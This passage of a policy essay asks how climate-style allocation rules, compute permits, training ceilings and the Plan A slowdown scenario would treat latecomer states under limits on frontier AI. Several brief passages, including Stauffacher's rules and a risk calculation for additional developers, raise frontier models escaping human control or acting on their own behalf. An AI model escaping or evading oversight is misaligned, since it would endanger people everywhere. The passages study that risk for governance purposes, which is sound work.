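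The security argument explains why Washington would want to know who uses chips in Malaysia, even if no one thinks a Malaysian model would be dangerous. The restrictions affect Malaysian developers because other companies might pass chips on or rent them out. BIS could reduce that side effect by quickly approving licences for local developers with verified customers. The exemption for American companies also has a security rationale, since the US government can investigate them more easily than foreign ones. But it gives them a commercial advantage, which a local competitor has reason to object to even if it accepts the need for checks.

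Others argue for restriction because of safety rather than rivalry with China. Scher and colleagues, who want to halt development altogether, would limit newcomers because any state that trained a dangerous enough system could harm everyone. Germany's foreign minister, Johann Wadephul, made a milder request at the UN for common safety requirements for the most capable models. He also worried that companies in just two countries hold most AI patents, so he evidently thought power could be shared more widely while those who have it meet strict requirements.

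A latecomer that claims a right to use AI in hospitals can fully accept this safety argument. The argument conflicts most with a claim to train frontier models, and less with a claim to build national models, some of which a strict enough limit would also cover. The American chip rules, by contrast, can stop a country from building even a modest national model if it can't get the chips, but they don't limit how large a model it may train with chips it already has.

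### Which claims have wide support

Almost every developing country quoted here wants to use AI, and no government in these debates denied that others should be able to. Giving more states a say in the rules also has wide support. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh cite a UN finding that only seven of the 193 member states had taken part in all of seven major AI governance initiatives, and 118 had taken part in none. Belize, Barbados, South Africa and the Congo all complained that others write the rules. There is also considerable support for adapting AI, mostly expressed as requests for training, open models and technology.

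Fewer governments have explicitly claimed a right to build national models. India has, and the civil-society networks want support for models built in the South. Malaysia and the Congo asked for a part in innovation or design without mentioning models. Cai and Guan (2026) offer a plausible explanation in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai. They argue that a country's capabilities limit what it can realistically seek. They class India and Brazil among the states that pursue technological autonomy, and most African Union members among those that put development first. By one count they cite, Africa has about 260 data centres, less than 6% of the American total. A country with few data centres may have more use for affordable computing and data in its own languages than for a right to train very large models.

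Cai and Guan expect these countries to cooperate on particular issues instead of forming a single bloc. They also argue that practical capabilities matter more than representation. The capabilities they list include evaluating models, regulating what the state buys, building datasets and getting access to computing, but not training frontier AI.

None of these speeches and statements expressly asserts a right to train frontier models. Jahangir and Hendrix quote only 11 governments, so another delegation may have gone further. Someone could try to derive such a right from India's words, from China's equal right to develop AI, or from the UN's 1986 Declaration on the Right to Development, but they would also have to show that access to AI is not enough for development and that a country must be able to build the most capable models itself.

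Governments may have left the claim out because they don't want it, couldn't afford to act on it, or see no need to claim something that no treaty forbids. Their silence does not mean they would accept a ban. India might well object to a ceiling that interfered with its own plans, and Milei would object to almost any ceiling. But Pakistan's complaint about gatekeeping and China's language of equal rights apply more clearly to an agreement that lets the early states keep training frontier AI while everyone else has to stop.

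## What would each climate baseline require if applied to AI?

Climate baselines divide up tonnes of carbon dioxide, or the work of cutting emissions. An agreement on frontier AI would need its own unit before anyone could work out what grandfathering or equal shares would give each state. The unit could be training compute, installed chips or the capability of finished models.

### What to count

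A tonne of carbon dioxide is a convenient unit because it does the same harm whichever country emits it, two tonnes do about twice as much harm as one, and a tonne emitted in 1950 still counts today.

Training compute is also fairly easy to count, which the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) lists as one of compute's advantages for inspectors. Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI* compares counting compute to measuring carbon at a smokestack, because cloud companies already track customers' use by the hour.

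But Christoph also concedes that "compute is not harm". One training run could produce a weather model, and another of the same size could produce a model that helps its users attack power grids. Danger also doesn't add up across training runs the way it does across tonnes of emissions. A hundred runs of 10^24 FLOP use as much compute as one run of 10^26, but a hundred small models are probably less dangerous than one large one. An agreement therefore has to limit single runs as well as totals, and developers may then try to pass off one large run as several small ones.

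Efficiency gains also change how much capability a unit of compute produces. Bornstein and Bedi (2026) argue in *AI Cap-and-Trade* that American chip controls pushed Chinese developers to do more with less. DeepSeek, for example, matched frontier models at a fraction of their cost by using only part of its model for each piece of text and compressing what the model had to hold in memory. If efficiency doubled every year, in about seven years a training run of 10^24 FLOP would produce what takes 10^26 today. A regulator who wanted to hold capability steady would have to keep lowering the compute limit. Carbon regulators don't have this problem, because a tonne of CO2 will cause about as much warming in 2033 as it does now.

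Chips are hard to count, even though they are physical objects. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch had identified the buildings that house just 15% of them, though it was looking only for large sites.

Even a complete register of chips would not settle which country each chip counts against. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were on American soil in May 2025, but American companies also own data centres abroad. If an American-owned data centre in Malaysia counts against Malaysia, the country could use up its share without training anything, whereas if it counts against the United States, Malaysia could host any number of them without using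 its share. Climate researchers face the same choice with emissions from exports, but there it changes most countries' shares by only a point or two. For a country that hosts many foreign data centres, the choice could determine nearly its whole share.

A limit on chips would also restrict the use of AI, because the same chips train models and run them. Bornstein and Bedi estimate that OpenAI alone uses about 10^27 FLOP a year answering prompts, roughly what it takes to train one of the largest models.

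Capability is the measure closest to what people fear, but evaluators can only test it properly once a model exists. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) also notes that models quickly reach the top of existing tests, which then no longer distinguish strong models from stronger ones. Capability also has no standard unit, like the tonne for emissions, that states could use if they disagreed about a test. Training compute is therefore the most likely unit, although it is only a rough measure of the danger.

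### Could early states owe an AI debt?

Historical responsibility would require adding up each state's past computing. Growiec and colleagues report that the total computing power ever used for frontier AI doubles every six months. If so, developers did half of this computing in the last six months and three-quarters of it in the last year. The start year would therefore hardly matter for AI, although it matters greatly for carbon. The end date would matter a lot, because a state that expanded quickly could overtake the others within a year or two.

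A large total would not prove that a state had caused lasting harm, because a finished training run leaves behind only a model, which its owner can delete.

The chips do accumulate, however. In an interview with Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, warns that if a slowdown collapsed after some years, the race could resume with ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster. This stock of chips is the closest AI equivalent to carbon in the atmosphere, but governments could remove it by having the chips destroyed.

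An AI debt would need some other basis, which could be racing. When early states race, everyone has less time to prepare, including states that took no part. Measuring this debt would require estimating how fast AI would have advanced without a given state, and each racer can reply that its rival would have gone just as fast. Kokotajlo thinks that Chinese progress largely piggybacks on American progress, so slowing the United States would slow China too. That would be a reason to assign the leader the largest debt. But if others have learned so much from American research, an American negotiator could ask for credit for it.

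Developers might also owe something for the data they took. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) says that most of the data used to train frontier models is already public. A novelist in Lagos and one in Chicago have the same complaint if a company trained on their books without paying, so this is not simply a debt that early states owe to latecomers. Developers could also settle it with money, so it is not a reason to let Nigeria train a frontier model.

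The third possible debt is for risk. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance each year of causing $1 trillion of damage abroad. Its developer then imposes an expected cost of $1 billion a year on foreigners, even if nothing goes wrong. If the model is retired without causing that damage, it is much less clear that the developer still owes them anything. Similarly, a driver who speeds through a village without hitting anyone has wronged the villagers, but they have no injuries to claim compensation for.

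Charging for risk in advance is easier. Bornstein and Bedi suggest that AI companies could pay a deposit and get it back with interest if the model causes no safety problems within a set period. States could extend this across borders, using the deposit to pay for damage abroad.

A risk debt would also work differently from a climate debt. Hickel treats countries that have emitted less than their fair share as in credit, which suggests that they are allowed to emit more. A state that has never put others at risk with AI might have a claim to money or protection, but it would be odd to say that its record gives it a right to put them at risk now.

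### Four invented states

The states and numbers in this example are invented, though A's population and its share of computing are close to those of the United States. A and B are early states, C is a large latecomer and D is a small one. A unit is a fixed amount of training compute per year. Together the four states use 100 units now and are forecast to use 150 without a deal. They agree to cap the total at 100, 50 below the forecast.

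| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population (billions) | 0.3 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0.2 |
| Units used now | 75 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Units forecast without a deal | 100 | 35 | 12 | 3 |
| Allowance under grandfathering | 75 | 20 | 4 | 1 |
| Allowance under equal shares per person | 9 | 42 | 42 | 6 |
| Allowance under a development index | 65 | 22.5 | 9.5 | 3 |

The development index works like the Responsibility and Capacity Index (RCI). It assigns 70% of the 50-unit cut to A, 25% to B, 5% to C and none to D. A's forecast is 100 units and its share of the cut is 35, which leaves it 65.

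Suppose that training one frontier model takes 20 units. Under grandfathering, A can train three a year, B can train one, and C and D can train none. The development index gives C more than twice what it uses now, but C still can't train a frontier model, and A and B can train exactly as many as under grandfathering. C can train frontier models only under equal shares, which give B and C enough for two each and leave A, the current leader, unable to train any.

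This happens because a training run can't be divided. A country with half as many emission allowances can run about half as many coal plants, but C can't use its 9.5 units to train half a frontier model. It can train a useful national model instead.

The results also depend on how many units it takes to train a frontier model. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* projects that frontier training runs will cost billions and then tens of billions of dollars if current trends continue. If a model took 45 units, no state could train one under equal shares, so a rule meant to spread access would in effect ban frontier training. If efficiency gains cut the requirement to 9 units, C could train a model under the development index too.

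Equal shares per person do little for D, because its population is small. Equal shares per state would give all four states 25 units, enough for one model each. That rule would be hard to defend for carbon, since small countries could emit far more per person than large ones. It makes more sense for something a country either has or doesn't have, but with nearly 200 countries, it could also mean nearly 200 frontier developers.

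### Why the development index stays close to current use

Under the development index, each state's allowance starts from a forecast that reflects its current use. A accounts for 75% of the computing now, 67% of the forecast and 65% of the final allowances. The index determines only how the 50-unit cut is divided. No state's allowance can exceed its forecast, so even if A made the whole cut, it would still have 50 units and C would have 12, which is too few to train a frontier model under any choice of weights.

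C could get an allowance of about 20 units by persuading the others that, without a limit, it would use 23 units instead of the 12 currently forecast.

Greenhouse Development Rights changes countries' positions much more in the climate case, because the cut there is nearly as large as forecast emissions, compared with only a third of the forecast in this example. A deeper cut wouldn't help C either. With a cap of 40 units, the same index would leave A with 23 and C with 6.5, so only A could train a frontier model. Climate negotiators could make up for a small allowance by paying for clean energy to replace coal. C would need some substitute for having its own frontier model, such as guaranteed access to someone else's.

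Dividing the cut in proportion to past use would give almost the same result. Most past computing is recent, so past shares should be close to current ones unless some state's use has been growing much faster than the others'. If A made 75% of the cut, B 20%, C 4% and D 1%, their allowances would be 62.5, 25, 10 and 2.5 units.

International Paretianism requires only that each state gain from the deal, and gives no state a fixed number of units. Under grandfathering, C gives up 8 of the 12 units in its forecast. If each is worth $1 billion to C, the deal must bring it at least $8 billion in safety, money or access to models. Under equal shares, A would give up 91 units, so at the same value per unit it would have to value the slowdown at $91 billion or more before it signed. A state that was never going to train anything loses no units, so it is owed no compensation, even if it would have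 liked the chance to train.

### Pooling and trading

Each rule in the example gives the four states enough for only four models, although the cap allows five. The other 20 units are split among states in amounts too small to train a model. Under the development index, C and D together have 12.5 units, and A and B have 7.5 left after training their own models. If all four pooled these units, they could train a fifth model.

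C and D would then depend on the two early states for over a third of the computing, and would have to agree with them on who controls the model. Once the model existed, each of them could run its own copy and decide for itself how to use it.

States have already considered combining their computing without a cap. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that European countries and other middle powers could probably train frontier models within a few years by combining existing, planned and affordable computing, though they would need to invest much more to keep up afterwards. The initiative also helped write a related memo on the Paris Peace Forum's website, which warns that "the window is closing". A cap that took effect before these countries had pooled their computing could permanently prevent them from developing frontier AI, unless it let members combine their allowances.

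If units can be traded, the allocation rule affects who trains less than it affects who gets paid. Suppose units sell for $1 billion each under equal shares and A wants to keep using 75. It has to buy 66 units for $66 billion, of which C receives about $38 billion, B $22 billion and D $5 billion. Training then happens exactly where it would under grandfathering, but C is much richer.

That would suit a government that mainly wants money for schools or for computing to run existing models. A government that wants to build frontier AI itself would have to turn the money down. It might also struggle to buy 20 units, because A could outbid it just to keep a rival out of the market. Limiting how many units one state may hold would help.

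### One ceiling for everyone

Many proposals set the same maximum size for every training run instead of giving states allowances. The proposed limits range from 10^24 FLOP in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty to 10^27 FLOP in the loosest versions. A state could train as many models below the limit as it could afford.

An equal ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would let nearly every state train the largest permitted model, but only a few could do so if the ceiling were 10^27. A three-month run of 10^24 FLOP takes a little over 300 of Nvidia's H100 chips, if they run at 40% of their top speed. At about $30,000 each, the price Bornstein and Bedi give, the chips would cost some $10 million. A run of 10^27 FLOP would take over 300,000 chips, costing about $10 billion.

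But the low ceiling also leaves the widest gap between the models that early states already have and those that latecomers are allowed to build. Under a ceiling of 10^27, a latecomer with enough money could still catch up, because the largest runs were only just approaching that size in January 2026, according to Bornstein and Bedi.

An agreement could narrow the gap by making early states retire their largest models or give everyone access to them. Publishing the weights would put latecomers on a more equal footing, but nobody could take the models back if they turned out to be dangerous.

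Efficiency gains would also narrow the gap if the ceiling stayed where it was. But regulators would probably lower the ceiling in response, because they may see a latecomer's progress as a growing danger.

A low ceiling is also harder to enforce. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites can reliably spot data centres above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100s. That many chips could complete a run of about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in three months. To enforce a ceiling of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to find rooms with a few hundred chips. Part of the burden would fall on latecomers, since a university in Nairobi, for example, might need to register its equipment.

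Koopmanschap and Barten think tracking new chips from the factory would remain feasible because so few companies make them. Seven of the eight proposals they compare include a register of where chips are, and three include export controls on AI chips. A latecomer outside the agreement could therefore lose access to chips even though it never accepted the ceiling.

### Permits and who gets the money

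Christoph proposes a market modelled on the European Union's carbon trading system, which he credits with helping to cut the emissions it covers by roughly 47%. A regulator would cap the total compute for high-stakes training runs and require developers to hold tradable permits for it. Independent evaluators would assess each developer, and developers with better safeguards would need fewer permits for the same run.

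The risk weights partly account for the difference between compute and harm, but they could favour established companies. Suppose a model takes 20 units. An experienced developer in A with a weight of 0.75 would need 15 permits, while a newcomer in C that couldn't yet prove its safeguards might have a weight of 1.5 and need 30. The difference would be fair if the newcomer really were more dangerous, but not if C only lacked qualified evaluators.

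Christoph would spend some of the auction revenue on this problem. The money could pay for auditing and evaluation in countries that lack them. He thinks this would spare emerging economies from having to choose between dependence and an unrealistic attempt at self-sufficiency.

A more generous version would divide the revenue equally among everyone. If the regulator sold all 100 units for $1 billion each, A would pay $75 billion for its usual amount and get back $9 billion. C would pay $4 billion and get back $42 billion. These are the same net payments as under equal shares with trading, so a government that objects to giving C 42 permits should object just as much to this auction. Christoph doesn't specify what share of the revenue poorer countries should get, which would largely determine how much his scheme helped them.

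Governments could also give permits away, as most carbon markets do at first. Bornstein and Bedi describe two common methods. Grandfathering multiplies a company's past emissions by a reduction factor, so a new company gets nothing. Benchmarking multiplies a company's output by a standard amount of emissions per unit, and then by an assistance factor. Regulators could raise the assistance factor for latecomers, but a company that has not yet trained a model has no output, so benchmarking would not help it train its first one.

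The proposed scheme covers the computing companies use to run AI and is meant to save energy and help smaller companies compete. It would reward a latecomer that ran small models efficiently, but it would not control who may train a dangerous model.

Growiec and colleagues' model gives latecomers another reason to care about the revenue. In a country behind the frontier, foreigners own part of the AI that people use, and the income from that part goes abroad. If AI services in C earned $50 billion a year and foreigners owned 80% of them, only $10 billion would stay with people in C. Growiec and colleagues say inequality within C would be the same whether the rest went to foreigners or to an AI that acts on its own behalf.

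In *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing*, Dennis and Manning find three main motives in calls to share AI's benefits with other countries: inclusive growth, technological self-determination in poorer countries, and geopolitical advantage. Shared revenue can support growth, but it does less for self-determination if the recipient country has to spend it on foreign AI services.

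### Plan A

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario from July 2026. The AI Futures Project calls it a recommendation rather than a prediction in its announcement post, *AI 2040*. In the scenario, the United States and China agree to slow down, and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human) arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Each country can check what the other does in its data centres. After an initial pause, they let companies train more capable models under a ceiling they raise together.

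Scott Alexander, who wrote part of the scenario, explains the terms for other countries in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). They become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules and in return get data centres on their territory, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth that AI creates. He calls including them "a nice gesture" that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country can do much with AI.

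Alexander thus compares what the others get with what they could do alone, which he thinks is very little. Some of them have more power than he allows. As Koopmanschap and Barten note, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML alone makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Friedman objects in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that the plan treats Taiwan and other third parties as side issues when the whole deal depends on them. Unlike Barbados, Taiwan and the Netherlands could use this power to get better terms.

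In Kokotajlo's more inclusive account, the agreement would eventually include every country with a major AI programme or part of the chip supply chain, and each would regulate its own companies. One of the plan's principles is to let other companies and countries catch up with the frontier. Developers would have to publish their research methods, and everyone would pause AI progress for years at about the level of the best human experts. By the time of that pause in the mid-2030s, companies in several countries would have reached that level.

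If it worked this way, C's position would be much closer to equal rules than to grandfathering. C would have to wait, but it could use published methods to reach the same ceiling as A and B. It would still need the chips and would have little say over when the ceiling rose.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, an online critique, argues that the plan has no real procedure for deciding what to ban. In the scenario, countries ban practices that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe. The critique objects that an agreement should constrain the use of power, not just inform it. One of the plan's authors replied that even this loose arrangement would be much better than the present race, and invited better ideas. The weighting matters more for a latecomer than for China, which already has plenty of clout.

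Host countries face stranger terms in a scenario that the blogger hardlyworking1 quotes in *Executive summary*. Under a deal between the two powers, China builds its new data centres in Canada and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. The scenario uses these locations because each is hard to defend against the rival power. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese data centres and China would destroy them first, with the roles reversed in Mongolia. This gives both powers a reason to keep the deal. Canada and Mongolia get money, jobs and a share of the AI economy, but they also become the places where a crisis would begin.

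thezvi, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, quotes a reader who can't imagine Canadian voters accepting thousands of Chinese data centres. He himself thinks it would not be especially hard if the economics worked out.

Plan A also uses compute permits. Countries trade them under a cap that holds economic growth to one doubling a year, and the proceeds pay for a dividend to citizens. According to Alexander, each American's dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033. He gives no figure for other countries' share, so it is unclear whether C would do better under Plan A than by selling its permits under equal shares.

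One reader, commenting online on the AI Futures Project's announcement, suggested changing the plan to let algorithms improve while tightly restricting the supply of chips. He thought this might by itself gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The change would be worse for most latecomers, because they need new chips to catch up and most existing chips are in the United States.

Kokotajlo and his colleagues put the chance of Plan A or something like it happening at only 5–20%.

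### Later limits for latecomers

States could also copy the Montreal Protocol and give latecomers the same limits at a later date. Delaying limits on emissions adds a fairly predictable amount of harm, but delaying them on frontier AI could let an exempt state train a model that the agreement exists to prevent.

It therefore matters how far latecomers may go during the delay. Suppose early states have models trained with 10^26 FLOP when they agree to a ceiling of 10^24. The agreement could let latecomers train models of up to 10^26 FLOP for ten more years, so that they could catch up with existing models but not surpass them. If latecomers had no limit during that time, they could overtake the early states, which would probably refuse to sign.

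Catching up still adds some danger, because each new developer is another place where a model could escape control or be stolen. If every developer had a 1% chance of such an incident each year, the yearly chance of at least one would be about 3% with three developers and nearly 10% with ten. Latecomers could reduce this risk by sharing one well-guarded facility, though they would give up some independence.

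Companies from early states might also move their training to exempt countries. If A's companies could no longer train large models at home, they could rent data centres in C and use up C's exemption without leaving it any expertise. To prevent this leakage, the agreement would have to count each training run against the home country of the company that controls it, much as American chip rules already depend on where a company has its headquarters.

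Negotiators would also have to set the limit that applies after the delay. If they based it on what C used in the last years of its exemption, C would have the same reason to inflate its use as Chinese chemical companies had before their Kigali limits. A fixed number of runs would avoid that. For example, each latecomer, or group of latecomers, could have the right to one inspected run of 10^26 FLOP within ten years, and save it until it had the staff and chips to use it well.

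## Should a right to develop frontier AI be the baseline?

If every state has a right to develop frontier AI, an agreement that stops a latecomer from developing it takes away something the latecomer is entitled to, even if the agreement also makes the latecomer safer. If no state has this right, the latecomer loses only an opportunity and needs some other ground for complaint. An intermediate view is that states have a claim to the benefits of frontier AI for their people and to a say in how others develop it, but no claim to train it themselves.

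Governments have stopped short of explicitly claiming a right to develop frontier AI, so the case for it has to draw partly on work in climate ethics, which was written about emissions rather than AI.

### Yes: states are equals

1. States are equals in law, so a freedom that some of them have belongs to all.
2. The early states trained frontier models without asking anyone's permission.
3. A state that depends on foreign models cannot fully govern itself.
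4. So every state has a right to train frontier AI, and a limit that stops a latecomer takes away something it had a claim to.

Equality between states, like China's language of equal rights, supports a latecomer's claim to the same rules as everyone else, but not a right to develop frontier AI if those rules forbid it.

The early states' past freedom to develop frontier AI is a weaker reason to give other states a right to do so. Tanneries once emptied their waste into rivers, but that doesn't give a new tannery the right to do the same. It might fairly ask the older firms to help pay for cleaner equipment if they grew rich while dumping was free. The climate treaties treated developing countries in roughly this way, giving them more time and some money but no right to emit a given amount.

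If we extend this analogy to AI, the states that develop frontier AI first can't plead ignorance as the early industrial countries could, because the heads of leading AI companies warn about the dangers of their own products. That may increase the compensation they should pay other states, but it doesn't give those states a reason to run the same risk.

The premise about self-government is stronger. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), the Oxford proposal for middle powers to pool their computing, argues that a state without frontier AI must choose between dependency and weakness. If it adopts American or Chinese models, the US or China could copy its sensitive data, withhold the best versions, or threaten to cut off access. If it avoids foreign models, it may fall behind in productivity, science and defence. The paper adds that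 citizens can't switch tax offices the way a company can switch suppliers. A government that runs public services on foreign models therefore passes its dependence on to all its citizens.

Still, a right to train would not free most states from dependence on foreign models, and it would not reduce Barbados's dependence at all. Abecassis and colleagues project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028, up from about $0.5 billion in 2025, and that the leading computing cluster will cost over $20 billion. They doubt that any middle power could sustain a frontier programme alone without something like a wartime economy.

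Self-government requires models that are good enough for the state's purposes and that nobody can take away. A rich state or a coalition could get these by training frontier models, which may be the only ones good enough for its armed forces. Most states would have to get them some other way.

### No: nobody has a right to impose the risk

1. Training frontier AI exposes people everywhere to a serious risk of catastrophe.
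2. Nobody has a right to expose others to such a risk without their agreement.
3. So no state has a right to train frontier AI.
4. A latecomer that an agreement stops from training therefore loses nothing it had a claim to.

In *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks*, a paper for the ICT4Peace Foundation, Stauffacher (2026) makes a similar point about AI. He argues that a country gives up little of its own development by agreeing to avoid outcomes that would endanger every country's development. He would limit binding rules to a few extreme risks: loss of control over the most advanced systems and their misuse for biological, cyber or military harm. The rules would cover only systems trained with at least 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP that also show capabilities well beyond those of earlier systems. Everything else would stay under national control or voluntary cooperation.

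People disagree about how serious the risk is, and it also varies between developers. A record-breaking training run produces a system whose abilities nobody has tested. A latecomer that repeats a run from two years earlier builds something much more familiar, though it could still be stolen or misused. The premise about risk therefore applies most strongly to the developers who are furthest ahead, all of whom are in early states.

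The premise about agreement needs a limit, because people expose each other to small risks all the time. Airlines fly over houses without asking the residents. Most people accept this because the risk is tiny, nearly everyone benefits from air travel, and every airline has to meet the same safety standards. If frontier training became that safe, there would again be a conditional right to train, and it would belong to anyone who met the standard, including states that started late.

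### The risk argument applies to early states too

The argument from risk applies to every state, regardless of when it started developing frontier AI. If nobody has a right to expose the world to a serious risk of catastrophe, the United States and China have no such right either. Stauffacher accepts this for his own rules, which would depend on "what systems can do, not who built them". An exclusive regime, in which only the early states may train frontier systems, would instead treat states differently according to when they started.

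Imagine a town with two fireworks factories close to people's homes. The council bans new factories because of the danger but lets the existing two carry on. A woman who wanted to open a third has no right to endanger her neighbours, so she can't complain that the ban took that right away. But she can ask why the danger is a reason to stop her and not the owners of the existing factories. She also lives in the town, so those factories still endanger her house.

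A latecomer can't build frontier AI, and its people remain exposed to what the early states build. If the premise about risk is true, the latecomer can fairly demand that the early states stop too. On the invented scores at the start, an exclusive regime would leave it 20 points short of what it is due under equal rules, even if those rules were a ban for everyone. The argument meant to show that latecomers lose nothing therefore gives them grounds for complaint, though different grounds from losing a right to train.

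Defenders of an exclusive regime therefore need a further premise, such as that the early states invested first and deserve to keep what they built. Bovens's defence of grandfathering could be extended to AI in this way, but it would give the regime only limited support. He defends claims to a share of a resource, not a licence to endanger people, and he accepts that a claim can lapse when it seriously harms others.

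Defenders could say instead that the early states' developers are more careful or more skilled. That argument would justify licensing by a safety standard, so a French developer that met the standard should get a licence and an American one that failed should lose it. The safety breaches at leading AI companies in 2026 make it harder to assume that experience makes developers safer.

A third premise is that the early states can stop the latecomers but nobody can stop the early states. That may well be true, but it has the same weakness as International Paretianism, since it could give a latecomer a reason to sign without showing that the latecomer has no complaint.

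The most promising premise is that somebody has to keep working at the frontier, and that as few developers as possible should do so. A few well-guarded laboratories might need advanced systems to learn how to control them, or to defend everyone against a state that cheats. The early states already have such laboratories, so using theirs would add the least danger.

If that is the reason, though, the early states would be training on everyone's behalf, and they should open the work to inspection by others, share what it produces, and stop when the reason no longer applies. A single international laboratory would serve the purpose as well as national ones, if governments could agree on it in time. The reason might also justify much less training than American and Chinese companies now do for profit.

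The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has a similar structure. It lets five states keep nuclear weapons but commits them to negotiate disarmament and promises other members access to peaceful nuclear technology. Stauffacher takes the treaty as both a model and a warning, because many developing countries think its promise of access was never properly kept.

### In part: benefits and a voice

1. The right to development protects people's standard of living and their part in decisions, not any particular means to these.
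2. People can get what they need from AI without their own state training frontier models.
3. Their state can rely on continued access to what they need.
4. So latecomers have a claim to AI's benefits and a voice in its rules, and a limit on training wrongs them only if it leaves them without these.

This answer applies an argument about emissions to AI. Shue distinguished subsistence from luxury emissions, and the Greenhouse Development Rights framework exempted income up to a threshold. Both were meant to protect the life that energy makes possible. A family needs a warm house, but it has no further claim to coal if something else will heat the house. By the same reasoning, a farmer needs to find out what is killing her maize, but it doesn't matter to her where the model she uses was trained.

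Some lawyers have made a similar case about AI directly. Effoduh, Eze and Ufot (2024), in *Legal Infrastructure for Inclusive Tech Development*, argue that closing the gap in AI between rich and poor countries is a legal duty and not charity. They base the duty on the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which commits its parties to international cooperation. They propose four tests of whether an arrangement is fair: who gets the benefits, who bears the costs, who has a voice in setting standards, and whether poorer countries gain capacity of their own. An exclusive regime that handed out free chatbots might do well on benefits and fail the other three. (The United States has signed the Covenant but never ratified it, so the treaty does not bind the state that matters most here.)

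The analogy with energy is imperfect because access to another country's model may give a latecomer the same answers as its own model would, but not the same control. A country with its own wind farm gets the same electricity as it would from coal, and controls the supply. The Malaysian and Congolese foreign ministers had a similar concern when they objected to being mere customers or users. People also learn by making things, so a country that only uses AI may never train the engineers who could build it. The 1986 Declaration gives people a right to take part in development as well as to enjoy the results.

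A supporter can reply that adapting models and working in a shared laboratory also teach people a great deal. This is reasonable, but it expands the claim, because latecomers would then need open models to adapt, computing power to run them on and places in joint projects, as well as a subscription to someone's service. With those additions, this is the most defensible of the three answers, provided that people can get what they need without frontier training and that their access is secure.

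### Does development need frontier training?

In its *World Development Report 2026* (2026), the World Bank says a country can benefit from AI in three ways, by adopting existing tools, adapting them to local conditions, or advancing the frontier. The Bank thinks all developing countries need to adopt and adapt AI, but that most cannot realistically aim to build frontier models in the near future. Five American companies expected to spend over $750 billion on AI infrastructure in 2026, more than Argentina's annual output. In the Bank's press release, *AI Offers Lifeline to Developing Economies in an Era of Weak Growth* (2026), its chief economist, Indermit Gill, said developing countries "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit.

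Some of the Bank's examples are very cheap. In Ghana, the mathematics tutor Rori works by text message on basic phones. Pupils who used it for two half-hour sessions a week over eight months gained nearly a year of learning, at about $5 per pupil. Another tool, Nuru, runs on a phone without an internet connection and recognised diseased leaves better than agricultural advisers did.

Adapting matters because imported tools often fail. An AI tool in Nigeria recommended far too many laboratory tests because it was trained on medical practice in rich countries. Elsewhere, a tool that screens for eye damage from diabetes rejected more than a fifth of nurses' photographs because the lighting in their clinics differed from the lighting in its training data. A larger frontier model trained in the same rich countries would not necessarily fix either problem.

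In many poor countries, the main obstacles to using AI are unreliable electricity, poor internet access and low literacy. In sub-Saharan Africa, 32% of rural schools lack regular electricity, 68% lack a consistent internet connection, and 89% of ten-year-olds can't read and understand a simple text. A government there that spent its money on training a model would be neglecting the obstacles that keep its people from using AI at all.

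The evidence is better for particular services than for whole economies. The World Bank concedes that firm evidence of faster growth or better services on a large scale is hard to find. In health care, only 0.2% of articles on AI measure what it does for patients or for the quality or efficiency of care. A tutoring trial in Ghana can show that some pupils learned more, but not how a country without frontier AI will fare if AI comes to do much of the world's research and office work.

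In the most optimistic scenario the Bank reports, AI raises potential growth in the 2020s from 1.2% to 3.6% a year in advanced economies, and from 4.1% to 4.9% in developing ones. Developing countries would still grow faster, but their advantage would shrink from 2.9 percentage points to 1.3, so they would catch up more slowly. Someone could accept that if they think the right to development only guarantees a decent minimum, but not if they think it promises living standards equal to other countries'.

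But these estimates don't show that the poorer countries would do better by training frontier models. Most rich countries have no frontier developer either. The Bank attributes about two-thirds of the gap in productivity gains to wider use of AI in advanced economies.

The Bank also includes advancing the frontier as a later step for countries that have gained experience. Malaysia spent decades assembling and making chips before one of its companies launched a locally designed chip in 2025. Indian, Emirati and African developers have already trained models from scratch to handle local languages better, although these projects are far smaller than frontier training. A permanent ban would matter little to a country that is still connecting its schools to the internet, but it would remove the last step for a country like India.

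All this favours the middle answer for poor countries in the near future. It applies much less to rich latecomers such as France, whose people already have electricity and schooling and whose complaint is mainly about geopolitical power.

### How far behind are open models?

A country that can't train frontier models can download open-weight ones, whose weights the developer has published. Epoch AI finds that since January 2026 the best open models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on an index that combines many tests.

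The lag seems to be longer for some tasks. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open model was six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and open models were about seven months behind at reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two recent open models four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

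Public tests may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares results on public and private tests and suggests that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A gap of four months could then be closer to eight. But the post also mentions that testing may overstate the gap, because testers sometimes run open models through outside companies that may degrade their performance.

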